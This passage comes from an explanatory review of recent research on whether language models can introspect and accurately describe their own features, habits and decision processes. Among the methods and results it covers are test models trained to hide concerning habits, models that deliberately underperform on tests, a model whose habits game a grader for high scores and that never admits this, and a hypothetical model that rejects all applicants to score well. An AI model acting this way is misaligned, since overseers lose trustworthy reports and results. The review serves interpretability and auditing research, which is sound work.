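- *Describe a feature.* The model says what kind of text activates a given feature, such as the names of cities. The ground truth is a published label, which other software produced by examining texts that activate the feature.
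- *Predict the effect of an internal change.* A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what.
- *Predict the effect of removing a hint.* The researchers run a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "Hint: A" and compare the answers.

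The first row of the table gives another model's rating, out of 100, of how closely the descriptions matched the labels. The other rows give the percentage of predictions that were completely correct. In the first row, the model under study was Llama-3.1-8B and the "different model" was Qwen3-8B. In the other rows, the roles were reversed.

| Task | Same model, trained | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
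|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predict the effect of an internal change | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training helped a great deal on every task. Models learned to explain themselves better, and with less training data, than they learned to explain each other. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored at most 74.1 when describing the smaller Llama's features.

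The ground truth is weakest for the features, because the labels are themselves descriptions that can be wrong. Li and colleagues also measured how well a description predicted when a feature would be active, and the trained Llama's descriptions did slightly better than the labels it had learned from.

It is less clear that the models were introspecting. In the first two tasks, the researchers fed the relevant activations into the model as though they were a word, so the model only had to interpret them, which is easier than finding them. An earlier model, Llama-3-8B, also described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, scoring 77.0. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining. A model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come from this similarity.

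In the third task, the trained Qwen could work out how it would answer without the hint and compare that with the answer it gave with the hint. Llama was less able to do this because its own answers would often have differed from Qwen's. The same kind of simulation could explain Binder's results.

### Getting models to admit what they have learned

Developers may want to know about a model's habits as well as its individual answers. For *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model, each to have a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools or introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own habit. They aimed to attach the adapter to a new copy and have that copy describe a habit the adapter had not been trained on.

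They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning habits, which other researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

The adapter also caused false confessions, often to habits from the adapter's own training. For example, the researchers attached it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Of these models' responses, 33.0% reported the behaviour, but so did 15.8% of responses from models that had other bad habits instead. A confession is therefore a reason to investigate further.

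Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In one experiment, a very small adapter attached to a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small probably couldn't have taught the model a new way to study itself. But they don't claim that the adapter makes models introspect in the strict sense.

A model can also report a habit without reporting the reason for it. One test model had learned dozens of habits, all of which served to get high scores from a system that graded its answers. It reported 2 of 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but even with the adapter it never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

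### A second predictor, or access to the process?

All this training rewards a model for giving the right report, regardless of how it produces the report. A model might learn to guess from the question what a model like itself would do, without using anything from the process it is describing. Its ability to predict its answers would then be separate from its ability to answer, and its predictions could be wrong whenever the way it answers changed.

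Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by letting the model's way of answering change while it learned to describe it. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would differ if they removed a hint or some other cue. The target reports were based on the model's behaviour before this training, but the training slightly altered how the model answered. A separate predictor that had learned these reports well would have kept describing the original model.

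The reports mostly described the model's new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, they matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals to help. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its answers close to the original ones. Without that training, the reports matched the old behaviour better.

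Guo and colleagues then copied the model's activations from one question to another. When this changed the model's answer, it also tended to change the model's report in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model whose answers they had allowed to drift. The first model therefore seems to use much of the same machinery to answer and to report. This is strong evidence that answering and reporting are not separate abilities, but a model that reports by simulating its own answer would produce the same results. Simulating an answer requires the machinery for answering but no memory of the earlier answer.

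Plunkett's study left open whether models trained to choose on behalf of invented people were only reciting stored facts about those people's preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found in a similar study that models which reported accurately used more similar internal components for deciding and reporting than models which did not. This overlap makes it less likely that a model is reciting a fact unconnected to its decision, though it doesn't show that the model is observing that decision.

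A stricter control is to change the state that the report describes while leaving the text the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* counts a report as introspection only if it changes when that state changes, a condition the paper calls grounding. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why this control matters in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, where they trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a given neuron was at a given word.

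Suppose a neuron is usually active on French words. A model asked about the neuron's activity at "bonjour" could give a high number just because it recognises French. If the true value is 3 and the model reports 2.9, the report looks accurate. But if a researcher sets the neuron to 8 and the model still reports 2.9, it can't have been reading the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, and they found it throughout the models they had trained in the ordinary way. These models' reports closely followed the natural values but often didn't reflect the altered ones, especially for neurons in later layers.

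They therefore trained other models on both kinds of value, minimising

$$L = wL_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)L_{\text{altered}} + \beta L_{\text{drift}}.$$

The first two terms measure the errors in reporting natural and altered values, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises changes to the model's ordinary text predictions. For the French neuron, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 on the natural value but 5.1² = 26.01 on the altered one. Ordinary training uses only the first error, so it has almost nothing left to correct.

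The new training removed most of the bypass. It also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, where the old clues were presumably less reliable. Tang and colleagues count a model as faithful only if it reports both natural and altered values well. A model that did well only on altered values might just be detecting an anomaly, as with injected concepts.

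The result is a long way from a model that can explain how it reached an answer. Models that had learned to report some neurons couldn't report others, so each neuron needed its own training. For the neurons, the "report" was a number from an extra output that the researchers had added to the model, and they accept that this arrangement could be called a probe. The training also had to change how the model processed the word in question. When the researchers left that processing unchanged, ordinary training produced reports that failed the test with altered values, even for early layers. Training therefore seems to have given these models a connection to the neuron that the original model lacked.

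Altering the state is the best of these controls because it can distinguish a report that depends on the state from one that depends on something that usually accompanies the state. But it can miss real access if other parts of the model compensate for the alteration. Comparisons with outsiders are weaker evidence, since a model may outperform an outsider by simulation or because it shares the target's general views. A researcher would need a test like swapping Texas for California after the model has answered "Austin" to rule out simulation as well.

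### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that developers train models directly for self-consistency, which includes agreement between what a model says about itself and what it does. A training program would compare the two, score them 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't, and try to raise the average score.

Suppose a model assesses 100 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's income. It always says that income wouldn't change its decision, but the decision changes in 30 of the pairs. If each wrong answer loses one point, its average score is −0.3. It can reach a perfect score by saying yes for those 30 pairs, or by continuing to say no and making the same decision on both applications. It could do the latter by rejecting every applicant, and it would then be truthfully saying that income makes no difference.

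Pres and colleagues want to use both self-description, which trains a model's explanations to match its behaviour, and self-alignment, which trains its behaviour to match its explanations. Self-alignment is sometimes what a developer wants. If a model says that it ignores an applicant's race, making that true is better than training the model to say that it considers race. But a perfect score reached through self-alignment wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about itself. And if the model had rejected an applicant because of her income before this training, its later claim to ignore income wouldn't help her understand the rejection.

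To guard against useless solutions, such as refusing everyone, Pres and colleagues suggest combining the new objective with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such limits reduce the drift without eliminating it. To tell whether the explanations improved or the behaviour changed, a developer can record the model's decisions before training and run the same cases again afterwards. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the original model unchanged and training a copy to explain it. However, training slightly changed the copy's own workings, so it was describing the original model's workings rather than its own.
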